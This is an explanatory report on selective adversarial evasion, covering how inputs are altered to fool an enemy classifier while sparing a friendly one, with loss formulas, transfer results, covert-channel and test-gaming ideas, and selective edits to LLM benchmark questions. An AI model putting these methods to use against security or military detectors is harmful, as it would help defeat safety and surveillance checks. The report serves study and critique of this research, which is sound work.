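# Selective adversarial evasion of automated detectors in security and military settings

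## What is selective evasion?

Selective evasion means altering an input so that one machine-learning model misclassifies it while another still classifies it correctly. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. This report mainly concerns automated detectors, which are models that decide from sensor data or files whether something of interest is present, and often what it is. Armies use them to find vehicles in aerial images, and security companies use them to identify malicious programs.

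Selective evasion began as a military idea. *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* (2017), a conference paper from South Korea, described doctored inputs as a severe threat to neural networks but also proposed using them on a battlefield to deceive an enemy's classifier while friendly classifiers still gave the right answer. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018) set out the scheme in a journal article, *Friend-safe evasion attack*. In a follow-up, *One-Pixel Adversarial Example that Is Safe for Friendly Deep Neural Networks*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019) gave the most concrete scenario, imagining a left-turn sign on ground that both armies drive over. After a tiny alteration, an enemy's self-driving vehicle takes it for a right-turn sign, while a friendly vehicle still reads it as left. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small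 photographs of planes, frogs, trucks and the like, rather than images of road signs.

In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) considered a more obvious use: evading detection by enemy forces without confusing one's own machines.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers. For example, the networks that Khan and colleagues built to classify handwritten digits took in images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. The numbers pass through a series of layers, most of which multiply them by weights (values learned in training) and add up the results. The last layer produces one raw score for each possible label. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that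 add up to 1. The classifier chooses the label with the highest number.

Suppose a sign classifier has three classes, "left", "right" and "stop", and gives a left-turn sign raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "left". A small change to the pixels then lowers the first score to 1.4 and raises the second to 1.6. The softmax values become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and the output changes to "right". A second classifier with different weights computes different scores from the same pixels and may still output "left", and selective evasion depends on this difference between the classifiers.

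An object detector has more to do, because a scene can contain many objects or none. It proposes boxes around parts of the image, gives each a label and a confidence score, and discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. It can therefore fail in more ways. If the threshold is 0.5 and an alteration lowers the confidence for a truck from 0.8 to 0.4, the detector misses the truck, even if "truck" was still the highest-scoring label. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.3 to detect the truck again, but this would cause more false alarms. The detector can also draw the box in the wrong place, or draw it correctly and give it the wrong label.

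Attackers may care a lot about which of these errors they cause. *ACTIVE* (2023), a paper on computed camouflage for vehicles, aimed to lower the detector's score for every valid class at once, so that the vehicle would go undetected as well as mislabelled. Mislabelling can also be useful on its own. The National Interest's *How China or Russia Could Trick a U.S. Spy Satellite* describes a US Navy research project on fooling image classifiers and gives the example of a unit that wants enemy surveillance to mistake a Honda Civic for a tank, or the reverse. This example is not selective, because it doesn't require anyone else's classifier to label the vehicle correctly.

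### A change with a limit on its size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone computes in order to make a model give a wrong output. The standard formal definition, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state it, includes a limit on the change. Take an input x with true label y, a classifier f, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. An altered input x′ counts as adversarial if

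D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε is a small number fixed in advance.

The limit on the size of the change is meant to guarantee that the true label stays the same. Without it, the definition would include cases where the model is not at fault. For example, anyone can make a classifier stop reading "left" by repainting the sign to point right, but the classifier would then be correct.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε caps how much each pixel may change. Another is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes, which is the measure behind the one-pixel road sign. Neither matches a real attacker's constraints very well. Carlini and colleagues call such limits "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend them because they make the problem well defined and because a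 model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. For malicious software, the size of the change may not matter at all, since the altered program has to keep working but can differ from the original as much as the attacker likes.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. For example, an attack meant to make the enemy's vehicle read "left" as "right" is targeted, while one meant to make it read anything except "left" is untargeted. Targeted attacks are harder, since every successful targeted attack also meets the goal of an untargeted one. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field, Biggio and Roli avoid using "targeted" for the choice of wrong label, pointing out that security researchers had long used the word for attacks on particular samples or a particular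 user. The term can also confuse because the model under attack is usually called the target model, even when the attack is untargeted.

All of this is evasion, because the attacker alters the input to a finished model without changing the model. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, which happens after deployment, from poisoning, which happens in training, when an attacker controls some of the training data or the model's parameters. Some attacks need both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model to trigger an error. Evasion requires less access than poisoning. An army that wants to mislead an enemy's detector controls its own vehicles and perhaps some road signs, but it is unlikely to control the enemy's training data.

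### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, typically of how the model was built but not of its trained parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model, and use it to develop the attack. In *SoK*, an attempt to formalize attackers' knowledge, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) distinguish access to a model's scores from access to its labels alone. Scores are more informative because an attacker can find the label by taking the highest score but cannot recover the scores from the label.

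Attackers almost always know something about the model they target. Biggio and Roli note that even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on.

The attacker needs to know something about both models. In the road-sign paper, Kwon and colleagues assume white-box knowledge of the friendly classifier and the enemy's. This is reasonable for the friendly classifier, which the attacker's own side built, but very optimistic for the enemy's.

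Transferability is the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to mislead others. It helps an attacker who has to work from a surrogate model, but hinders one who wants to leave a second model unaffected.

### Two conditions at once

The military papers speak of an enemy classifier and a friendly one. The more general terms are the target model, which the attacker wants to mislead, and the spared model, which must stay correct. Write T for the first and S for the second. An altered input x′, within the size limit, achieves selective evasion if

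T(x′) ≠ y and S(x′) = y.

Both conditions must hold for the same input. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, gives the same pair of conditions for systems that identify faces. Khan and colleagues extend the definition to any number of models, some of which must all output one chosen wrong label while the rest output the true one. They also point out that the definition assumes that an input meeting all the conditions exists. If two models made exactly the same mistakes, there would be no such input.

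By definition, the inputs that fool T and spare S are a subset of the inputs that fool T. Sparing S may therefore increase the size of the smallest change the attacker needs, but it can't reduce it.

Researchers report three measures. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the target model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, labels as the wrong class the attacker chose. Friend accuracy is the share that the spared model still classifies correctly. Distortion is the distance between the original input and the altered one. Distortion figures are useful mainly for comparing results on the same kind of image with the same measure of distance. For example, Kwon and colleagues report values of about 2 for handwritten digits and between 27 and 50 for small colour photographs, and describe both as small.

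The two rates are easy to misread. The table gives five invented cases, each with 100 altered images of road signs.

| Invented case | Attack success rate | Friend accuracy | Images that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint covers most of the sign | 98% | 3% | 2 |
| The change is too faint to matter | 2% | 98% | 1 |
| The two models fail on the same images | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The two models fail on different images | 50% | 50% | 50 |
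| Selective evasion that works | 95% | 94% | 90 |

Covering an object in paint can produce a high attack success rate, and changing almost nothing can produce high friend accuracy. The third and fourth rows have identical rates, yet the attack never achieves its purpose in one case and does so half the time in the other. The two rates only set bounds on the share of inputs that meet both conditions, which is at least their sum minus 100% and at most the smaller of the two. When both rates are high, the bounds are close together and the ambiguity is mostly gone. Hyun Kwon, of the Korea Military Academy, reports a 98.5% attack success rate and 87.3% friend accuracy for a selective attack on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. If both figures cover the same inputs, between 85.8% and 87.3% of them did what the attacker wanted. When the rates are in the middle range, a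 paper needs to report the joint figure directly.

Attack results also depend on how accurate the models were to begin with. The two classifiers in the road-sign paper labelled about 92% of ordinary test images correctly. On a random sample of such images, the attacker would therefore have a "success rate" of nearly 8% against the enemy's classifier without altering any images, and a friend accuracy of 92% would mean that the attack had not harmed the friend's classifier. Many researchers deal with this by starting only from inputs that the models already classify correctly.

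### Camouflage, jamming and luck

Ordinary camouflage removes or hides the evidence that any observer would use. A net over a tank makes the tank harder for the enemy's detector, the enemy's soldiers and friendly pilots to see, and its design does not have to be computed with a model. Selective evasion leaves enough evidence for the spared model to use. In the visible spectrum, the result can be conspicuous. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, examined adversarial patches (visible printed patterns computed to mislead a detector) in overhead images. It concluded that the patches may fool object detectors but are easy to uncover, and it questioned whether they should be called camouflage.

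Jamming floods a sensor or radio link with interference until nothing useful gets through. In NIST's terms, it resembles an availability breakdown, in which users can't get reliable service. Evasion is an integrity violation, in which the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. The operator of a jammed radar can usually tell that something is wrong, while a detector under evasion continues to produce normal-looking output. Jamming is also hard to confine to one side when both use the same frequencies. The two categories can overlap. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used perturbed but harmless images to make content filters reject legitimate requests, so the filters' wrong answers denied users service.

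Selective evasion is hardest to distinguish from an attack that simply fails to transfer. If a perturbation computed against one model fools that model, and a second model happens to classify the result correctly, both conditions hold. Early definitions allowed for this. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) described adversarial samples as inputs that the targeted network gets wrong and that humans "or other classifiers" get right. Later work made the second model's correct classification part of the aim. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, notes that earlier studies had seen some adversarial examples affect only one model and others transfer widely, but that attacks on text had rarely made selectivity an explicit objective.

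It takes more than one altered image to tell selective evasion from an attack that spares the friendly model by chance, because an attacker who ignored that model has no reason to expect it to stay correct on the next image. An attacker who made perturbations against the target model alone, then tested them on the friendly model and kept only the images it classified correctly, would also be practising selective evasion, because the requirement that the friendly model stay correct would have determined which images to use.

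## How can one input fool one model and spare another?

Kwon and colleagues' method uses feedback from both models while altering an image, instead of checking the friendly model afterwards. It changes the image a little at a time until the enemy's classifier misclassifies it and the friendly one classifies it correctly.

### The friend-safe objective

The two conditions in the definition, T(x′) ≠ y and S(x′) = y, are hard to search with directly. A label either flips or it doesn't, and until it flips, it gives no sign of whether the last change helped. The method therefore replaces each condition with a loss, a number that falls gradually as the image gets closer to meeting the condition. It adds up three losses and looks for the image with the smallest sum:

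total loss = L_target + L_spared + L_distortion

L_target is high while the target model still outputs the true label. L_spared is high when the spared model stops outputting it. L_distortion is the distance between the original image and the altered one. Including it keeps the search from changing the whole image to meet the other two conditions.

*Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper about attacks on a single model, uses a simple loss adapted from a well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The loss that pushes a model towards a wanted label is the highest score among all the other labels minus the wanted label's score. It is positive while another label is ahead and negative once the wanted label leads. In a friend-safe attack, the wanted label is the true one for the spared model and a wrong one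 for the target model.

For example, suppose the sign classifier gives raw scores of 2 for "left", 1 for "right" and 0 for "stop", and the attacker wants it to output "right". The loss is 2 − 1 = 1. Once the scores for "left" and "right" have moved to 1.4 and 1.6, the loss is −0.2 and the attack has succeeded. Suppose the friendly classifier gives the same sign scores of 3, 0.5 and 0. Its loss for "left" is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the attacker can reduce the lead of "left" considerably before the friendly classifier makes a mistake.

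To reduce the sum, a program computes the sum's gradient, which lists how fast the sum would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The program nudges each value in the direction that lowers the sum, runs the new image through both models, and computes the gradient again. Each nudge is tiny because the gradient is only accurate close to the current image. In the single-model attacks of the companion paper, the search took 500 rounds for a handwritten digit and 6,000 for a small colour photograph. The models' weights stay fixed throughout.

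When losses are added together, a large gain on one can hide a failure on another. The one-pixel method of Kwon and colleagues maximizes the friendly model's confidence in the true label plus the enemy model's confidence in the chosen wrong label. An image with confidences of 0.99 and 0.40 (total 1.39) therefore scores higher than one with 0.75 and 0.60 (total 1.35), even though the enemy model may still classify the first image correctly. Carlini and Wagner's loss limits this problem with a floor, so increasing a label's lead beyond a set margin doesn't lower the loss further.

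An attacker can also give the losses different weights. *Priority Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Multiple Deep Neural Networks* applied this to attacks on several models at once and found that the weights controlled the success rate against each model. An army that cared more about not confusing its own vehicles than about confusing the enemy's could put most of the weight on L_spared.

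### A toy case with two linear classifiers

The extra change an input needs to spare the second model is hard to calculate for real networks, but for two linear classifiers it takes only basic geometry.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, a positive score means "vehicle" and a negative score means "no vehicle". The target model's weights form the vector w_T and the spared model's weights form the vector w_S, both of length 1. Moving the input a distance d in the direction directly opposite to a model's weight vector lowers that model's score by d, the most that any move of that length can.

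Both models correctly score the original input +1. The attacker must lower the target's score to −0.2 and keep the spared model's score at +0.2 or more, which leaves a safety margin of 0.2 on each side of zero.

If the spared model did not matter, the shortest change would be a move of length 1.2 directly against w_T. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* gives the general rule that the smallest perturbation is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. That distance is 1 here, and the margin adds 0.2.

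The effect of this move on the spared model depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The move lowers the spared model's score from 1 to 1 − 1.2c, which is at least 0.2 as long as c is no more than 2/3. At c = 0.5, for example, the spared model's score is still +0.4, so the smallest change that works has length 1.20, the same as if the spared model did not exist.

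Above 2/3, the attacker has to add a second move that raises the spared model's score without raising the target's. The cheapest one is at right angles to w_T, so it leaves the target's score alone. In the best such direction, each unit of length raises the spared model's score by √(1 − c²). The attacker has to make up a shortfall of 1.2c − 0.8, so the sideways move has length

s = (1.2c − 0.8) / √(1 − c²).

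The two moves are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the whole change has length √(1.2² + s²). At c = 0.9, s is 0.28 / 0.436 = 0.64 and the total is 1.36. At c = 0.99, s is 0.388 / 0.141 = 2.75 and the total is 3.00. At c = 1 the two models are identical and their scores always move together, so no change of any size can lower the target's score by 1.2 while lowering the spared model's by only 0.8.

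| Cosine between weight vectors | Angle | Spared model's score if the attacker ignores it | Smallest selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | +0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 26° | −0.08 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 8° | −0.19 | 3.00 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | −0.20 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0° | −0.20 | none exists |

Fooling only one model takes a longer change as the models become more alike, but the increase is uneven. Sparing the other model adds nothing to the length up to a cosine of 2/3, and only 13% at 0.9. The added length then climbs steeply, and once the angle between the models is small, halving the angle roughly doubles the added length. If the attacker's changes could be no longer than 1.5, selective evasion would become impossible at a cosine of about 0.93, well before the models were identical.

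The third column of the table shows that, at a cosine of 0.5, an attacker who knew nothing about the spared model would still have spared it. High friend accuracy in an experiment can therefore come from differences between the models, even if L_spared contributes nothing. To see what L_spared contributes, researchers need to compute perturbations against the enemy's model alone and measure how often the friendly model is still correct on them.

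Over a very small change to the image, a neural network's score changes almost linearly, with the gradient taking the place of the weight vector. The toy case therefore also gives an idea of what happens during the search. When both models' losses are active and equally weighted, the target's loss pushes the image along −w_T and the other model's loss pushes it along +w_S. For similar models, these pushes nearly cancel. When the cosine between w_T and w_S is 0.9, the combined push lowers the target's score by a tenth as much as the target's push alone, and at 0.99 by a hundredth as much.

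### What the experiments found

The 2017 conference paper, *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The 2018 journal article added the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Kwon and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate and 100% friend accuracy on both collections, so every altered image must have met both conditions. The distortion on MNIST was 2.18 for targeted attacks and 1.54 for untargeted ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was 49.02 and 27.61.

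The companion paper gives distortions for attacks on a single model with no friend to spare, so we can roughly estimate how much distortion sparing the friend adds. Its untargeted figures come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the rest come from attacks that aim at a randomly chosen wrong label, which makes them close to targeted attacks.

| Images and attack | One model, nobody spared | Friend-safe | Extra distortion |
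|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.40 | 1.54 | 10% |
| MNIST, chosen wrong label | 1.99 | 2.18 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 27.41 | 27.61 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen wrong label | 42.32 | 49.02 | 16% |

The percentages come from two papers that may have used different networks and images, so they are only indicative. They do suggest that sparing the friend added little difficulty. In terms of the toy case, the two models behaved like classifiers with clearly different weight vectors.

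The two 100% success rates are less impressive than they look. In the companion paper, the method had no fixed limit on the size of the change, and the reported distortions are those at which every attack had succeeded. The worst CIFAR-10 image needed a distortion of 177.4, over four times the average. If the friend-safe search worked the same way, a 100% success rate means that a suitable image always existed at some distance from the original, and the distortion is the more informative result.

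Kwon and colleagues tested a strict limit by letting the attack alter only one pixel in each of 200 CIFAR-10 photographs. The program generated candidate pixels, kept the best ones and combined them into new candidates, without following a gradient. Targeted attacks worked on 13.5% of the photographs and untargeted ones on 26.0%. The ordinary one-pixel attack, which doesn't have to spare the friend, achieved 15% and 33.5%. Sparing the friend therefore reduced successes by about a tenth in targeted attacks and over a fifth in untargeted ones. With five pixels, the friend-safe rates rose to 20.5% and 52.0%.

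The paper adds that its method "protects 100% of the friendly classifiers". This figure appears to count only the successful images, where the friendly model is correct by definition. If so, the most informative numbers in the paper are 13.5% and 26.0%, the joint rates for fooling one model and sparing the other.

Later variants used other kinds of data. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) reports a 92.2% attack success rate and 91.4% friend accuracy on photographs of faces. If both rates cover the same images, between 83.6% and 91.4% of them met both conditions. *Toward Selective Adversarial Attack for Gait Recognition Systems* (Kwon, 2023) reports the 98.5% and 87.3% rates mentioned earlier, on a public database of people walking. Kwon's group has also extended the scheme to audio. Kwon's publication list, *International SCI(E) Journal*, includes a November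 2025 paper on protecting one model while misleading others without full access to them.

Friend accuracy reached 100% on digits but not on faces or gaits. The friendly model may have made mistakes on ordinary images too, the two models may have been more alike, or the search may have put more weight on fooling the target model than on sparing the friendly one. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

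### How large were the changes?

These papers rely heavily on their distortion figures, but it is not clear what the figures measure. The companion paper calls its measure L2, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. But its formula takes the root of each square before adding them up, which gives the sum of the absolute changes. Elsewhere, the paper calls the distortion L0, which usually means the number of changed pixels.

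The maximum change reported for CIFAR-10, 177.4, cannot be a straight-line distance if the colour values ran from 0 to 1, as they did according to the paper. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so even changing every number from 0 to 1 would give a distance of only √3,072, or 55.4. Either the figures are sums of absolute changes, or the colour values ran over a wider range, such as the usual 0 to 255.

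For CIFAR-10 this hardly affects the conclusion, because the change would be hard to see either way. If 49.02 is a sum of absolute changes, the average colour value moved by about 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If it is a straight-line distance on that scale, the typical change was just under 1 step.

The choice of measure matters more for the digits. A straight-line distance of 2.18 on the scale from 0 to 1 means a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255 at each pixel, whereas a sum of 2.18 means an average change of less than 1 step. The companion paper describes its altered digits as slightly distorted to the human eye, which fits the straight-line reading better. The figures for the two collections may therefore use different measures or scales, so 49.02 and 2.18 are not evidence that the photographs needed over twenty times as much alteration as the digits. The percentages in the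 table above are safer to use because each compares images from the same collection, but they still assume that the two papers measured distortion in the same way.

### From small images to a battlefield

The experiments support a narrower claim than the military scenario. They used no battlefield data, only two collections of tiny images, each with one of ten possible labels. A distant vehicle in an aerial photograph might well cover as few pixels, but a detector would have to find it in a large scene before labelling it. The attacker in the experiments could also set each pixel of an image file to an exact value, which is impossible with paint on a road sign.

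The gradient method also needs white-box access to both models, because the gradient of L_target depends on the weights of the enemy's model. The one-pixel search needs only the models' confidence scores, but it needs many of them. With 400 candidates over 100 rounds, it reads roughly 40,000 scores from the enemy's model for each image.

The two classifiers in the one-pixel paper were both ResNets, a common design for image networks. They learned from the same 50,000 training photographs and had nearly identical accuracies. This similarity made selective evasion harder than it might be in practice. Two armies would probably build models that had less in common, and the toy case suggests that this would make it easier to spare the friendly model. It would also make it harder for either army to guess what the other's model was like. Selective evasion worked even between two such similar models,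 which is probably the most interesting result in these papers, because it means that networks with similar training and equal accuracy can fail on different inputs.

### When the friendly model is right for the wrong reason

L_spared rewards any change to the pixels that makes the friendly model output the true label, even if the model would have misclassified the original image. Friend accuracy therefore does not necessarily measure how well the model can still recognize what is in the picture.

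Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied this effect by itself in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* They define a hypocritical example as a misclassified input that someone has perturbed, within a small limit, so that the model classifies it correctly. The original input gives f(x) ≠ y but the perturbed one gives f(x′) = y, which is the reverse of an adversarial example. They were concerned that someone who wanted a poor model to pass a safety test could alter the test images, or could pose as a road cleaner and alter the stop signs along the route where self-driving cars take their licensing test.

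One network had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, and it classified 9.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve with ten labels. Changing each colour value in the test photographs by at most 8 steps out of 255 raised its accuracy to 100%. Perturbations also raised the accuracy of a simple untrained network, whose weights were still random, from 8.56% to 99.56%. Untrained networks of two more elaborate designs reached only 57% and 41%, but most models with some training, however bad, got close to 100%.

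Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, found the same thing with better models. They reversed the direction of a standard attack, so that each step made the correct label more likely. This raised the accuracy of three networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from between 72% and 76% to 100%. The team then allowed much larger changes, which made the pictures unrecognisable to humans. The networks still labelled between 78% and 92% of these images correctly, a higher share than for the originals.

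So a friendly model can have a friend accuracy of 100% and still be useless on ordinary images. The same can happen in the toy case. Suppose the cosine is 0.5 and the spared model misclassifies the original input, scoring it −0.1. A change of length 1.59 brings the target's score to −0.2 and the spared model's to +0.2. The attacker does the same calculation as before, but with a larger shortfall to make up, and the result counts as a success on both measures.

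This may have happened in the friend-safe experiments. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the companion paper misclassified nearly 9% of ordinary photographs. If the friendly model was about as accurate and the researchers kept the photographs it got wrong, it could have reached 100% accuracy only if the perturbations corrected its mistakes. That would make the model look better than it was.

Kwon and colleagues propose extending this to a covert channel, a hidden way of sending messages, by swapping the roles of the two models. The sender alters a photograph of a frog so that outsiders' classifiers still output "frog" while the recipient's outputs "truck", and the wrong label is the message. If a perturbation can make a chosen model output "truck" for a frog, a friendly model's output of "frog" is weak evidence that it recognized a frog.

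An army might reasonably not care whether the friendly classifier responded to the arrow or to the perturbation, as long as its own vehicles turn left at the altered sign and the enemy's turn right. The perturbation might even make the friendly model more reliable on that sign than on an ordinary one. Some researchers pursue this kind of effect. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) aims to protect privacy by transforming images so that one chosen model can classify them while any other model does badly.

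If the friendly classifier is right only because the perturbation was computed for its exact weights, it may go wrong after a routine software update, and an allied army's classifier may be wrong from the start. A friendly model that still relied on the image's original features, such as the arrow, would be more likely to stay correct after such changes. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by reporting the friendly model's accuracy on the same images before alteration, and by testing the altered images on a second friendly model that had the same training but was not used to compute the perturbation.

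## How much must the attacker know about both models?

An army that can't get the weights of the enemy's model has to compute its perturbation on a surrogate model. But a perturbation that transfers from the surrogate to the enemy's model may also transfer to the army's own model.

### Why perturbations transfer

One explanation for why perturbations transfer between models is that the models' decision boundaries lie close together. A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another, and a perturbation works by pushing an input across it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared pairs of models and found that the distance from an ordinary input to a model's boundary was, on average, larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries in the same direction. A push that takes the input well past one boundary therefore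 tends to take it past the other. To fool only one model, a perturbation has to leave the input between the two boundaries or follow a direction in which the gap is wide. Transfer isn't guaranteed, though. The same paper constructs a variant of a handwritten-digit dataset on which perturbations fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

Another explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns in the data that predict the label well, but they mean nothing to people and small changes can destroy them. Two networks that learn from similar photographs may pick up the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds the pattern for "truck" can fool both.

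The main evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs until a network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the perturbed photographs with those wrong labels, so a frog might be labelled as a truck. The new network still classified 62.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly, when guessing would have given about 10%. Since the original content of the training photographs did not match their labels, the network must have learned to recognise each class from the perturbations.

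Crawford and colleagues also computed a different kind of perturbation, which they call bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. They added a loss term that kept a group of identically trained networks predicting the true label, which is in effect the friend-safe objective with several friends. These perturbations fooled the original network 98.1% of the time, but a network trained on images perturbed this way classified only 11.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it had learned almost nothing.

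A bug, meaning a perturbation that fools one model but not a similar one, suits a selective attacker, but it is fragile. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, 85.7% of the altered images went back to their true label and only 3.9% kept the wrong one. Images with ordinary perturbations kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. This fragility is a problem for an attacker who wants to fool only one of two nearly identical models. Two armies' models would probably differ more than that. One might rely on a pattern that the other never learned, and a perturbation that used this pattern could be both selective and robust, though the experiment didn't test this.

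Larger changes are also more likely to affect similar models. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network without taking four sister networks into account. When they changed each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks shifted the sister networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did. An attacker who needs a large change therefore can't rely on chance to spare a similar model.

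*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) estimates transfer without running an attack, using the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients on the same input. This is the quantity called c in the example with two linear classifiers. A higher cosine means that the perturbations computed on the two models are more alike. An ordinary attacker needs a high cosine between the surrogate and the target. A selective attacker also wants a low cosine between the target, which is the enemy's model, and the spared model, which is the army's own. The surrogate therefore has to resemble the enemy's model more closely than the army's own model does.

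Much of the research on transfer serves the ordinary attacker. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024), a paper partly from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, seeks perturbations that fool models the attacker knows nothing about. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer rates of up to 83.74% between classifiers of aerial and satellite images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used a group of public image models to compute perturbations that misled closed commercial systems.

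### Results at three levels of knowledge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, had the opposite aim. They imagine a carmaker that wants its rival's self-driving cars to malfunction at an altered object while its own cars behave correctly. Their method combines the losses of all the models involved:

total = Σ λᵢ L(target model i) − Σ λⱼ L(spared model j)

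L is high when a model's score for the true label is low compared with its other scores, and the weights λ set how much each model counts. The program searches for the image with the highest total, which rises when the target models are wrong and falls when the spared models are wrong. This objective is close to the friend-safe one, but it allows several models on each side and caps the size of the change instead of adding distortion to the loss. The team set the cap high, at 32 steps out of 255, to make perturbations transfer more and so make sparing harder.

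The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and three common network designs (ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121). In a control without the sparing term, perturbations computed against ResNet50 alone fooled it 99.61% of the time on CIFAR-10 and also fooled VGG16 74.78% of the time. With the combined loss and full access to both models, ResNet50 was still wrong 99.55% of the time, but VGG16's errors fell to 1.24%. Differences between the models alone therefore did not account for the friend model's high accuracy in this test.

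In the gray-box tests, the attacker had full access to the target but knew only how the spared model was built. Wang and colleagues trained a surrogate for the spared model and used it in the combined loss. Some surrogates had the same design as the spared model, and others had related designs, such as VGG11 and VGG19 in place of VGG16.

In the black-box tests, the team computed many perturbations on a third network, tried them on the two models and sorted them into four groups by whether they fooled both models, only the target, only the model to be spared, or neither. They then trained a classifier to predict the group from the perturbation alone. Classifiers trained separately for each type of object were right 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The attacker can then adjust a new perturbation until the classifier puts it in the "only the target" group.

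| Attacker's knowledge | Target fooled, CIFAR-10 | Spared model's errors, CIFAR-10 | Target fooled, ImageNet | Spared model's errors, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target, no attempt to spare | 99.61% | 74.78% | 99.87% | 50.28% |
| Full access to both | 99.55% | 1.24% | 99.63% | 0.58% |
| Full access to the target, surrogate of the spared model's design | 99.44% | 5.75% | 99.28% | 26.34% |
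| Full access to the target, two surrogates of related designs | 99.36% | 20.03% | 99.43% | 32.86% |
| Queries to both models only | 52.9% | 14.6% | 50.8% | 20.4% |

The first four rows use ResNet50 as the target and VGG16 as the spared model. The last row uses DenseNet121 as the target and averages the results for ten classes.

Wang and colleagues summarize the gray-box and black-box results with the spared models' low error rates, 5.26% and 12%, which don't show how often the attacks fooled the target. In the test with the 5.26% rate, the target was wrong 94.16% of the time, so the attack was still strong. Another pair of models had a lower spared-model error rate, 2.99%, with a 91.67% success rate. In the test with the 12% rate, the target was wrong only 52.90% of the time. If both rates in that test cover the same images, the attack fooled the target and spared the other model on between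 41% and 53% of them.

The gray-box results with a surrogate of the same design are probably too favourable. The team made the surrogate by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it. If the other layers started from the spared model's weights, as this suggests, the surrogate began as a near-copy that a real gray-box attacker couldn't have made. The surrogates of related designs are a better guide to what such an attacker could do. Using one of them left VGG16 with errors of 31% to 42% on CIFAR-10, and using two together reduced this to 20%. On ImageNet, even two surrogates removed only about a third of the errors.

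### Selective edits to exam questions

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* tested the idea on text, using 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The researchers replaced words or altered single characters in the questions to make one of three language models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B) choose wrong answers.

Edits made without any instruction to spare the other two models affected all three. The paper reports that the average difference in lost accuracy between the target and the others was rarely more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, but in its table the target lost between 0.065 and 0.135 more than the average of the other two. Even these edits were therefore somewhat selective.

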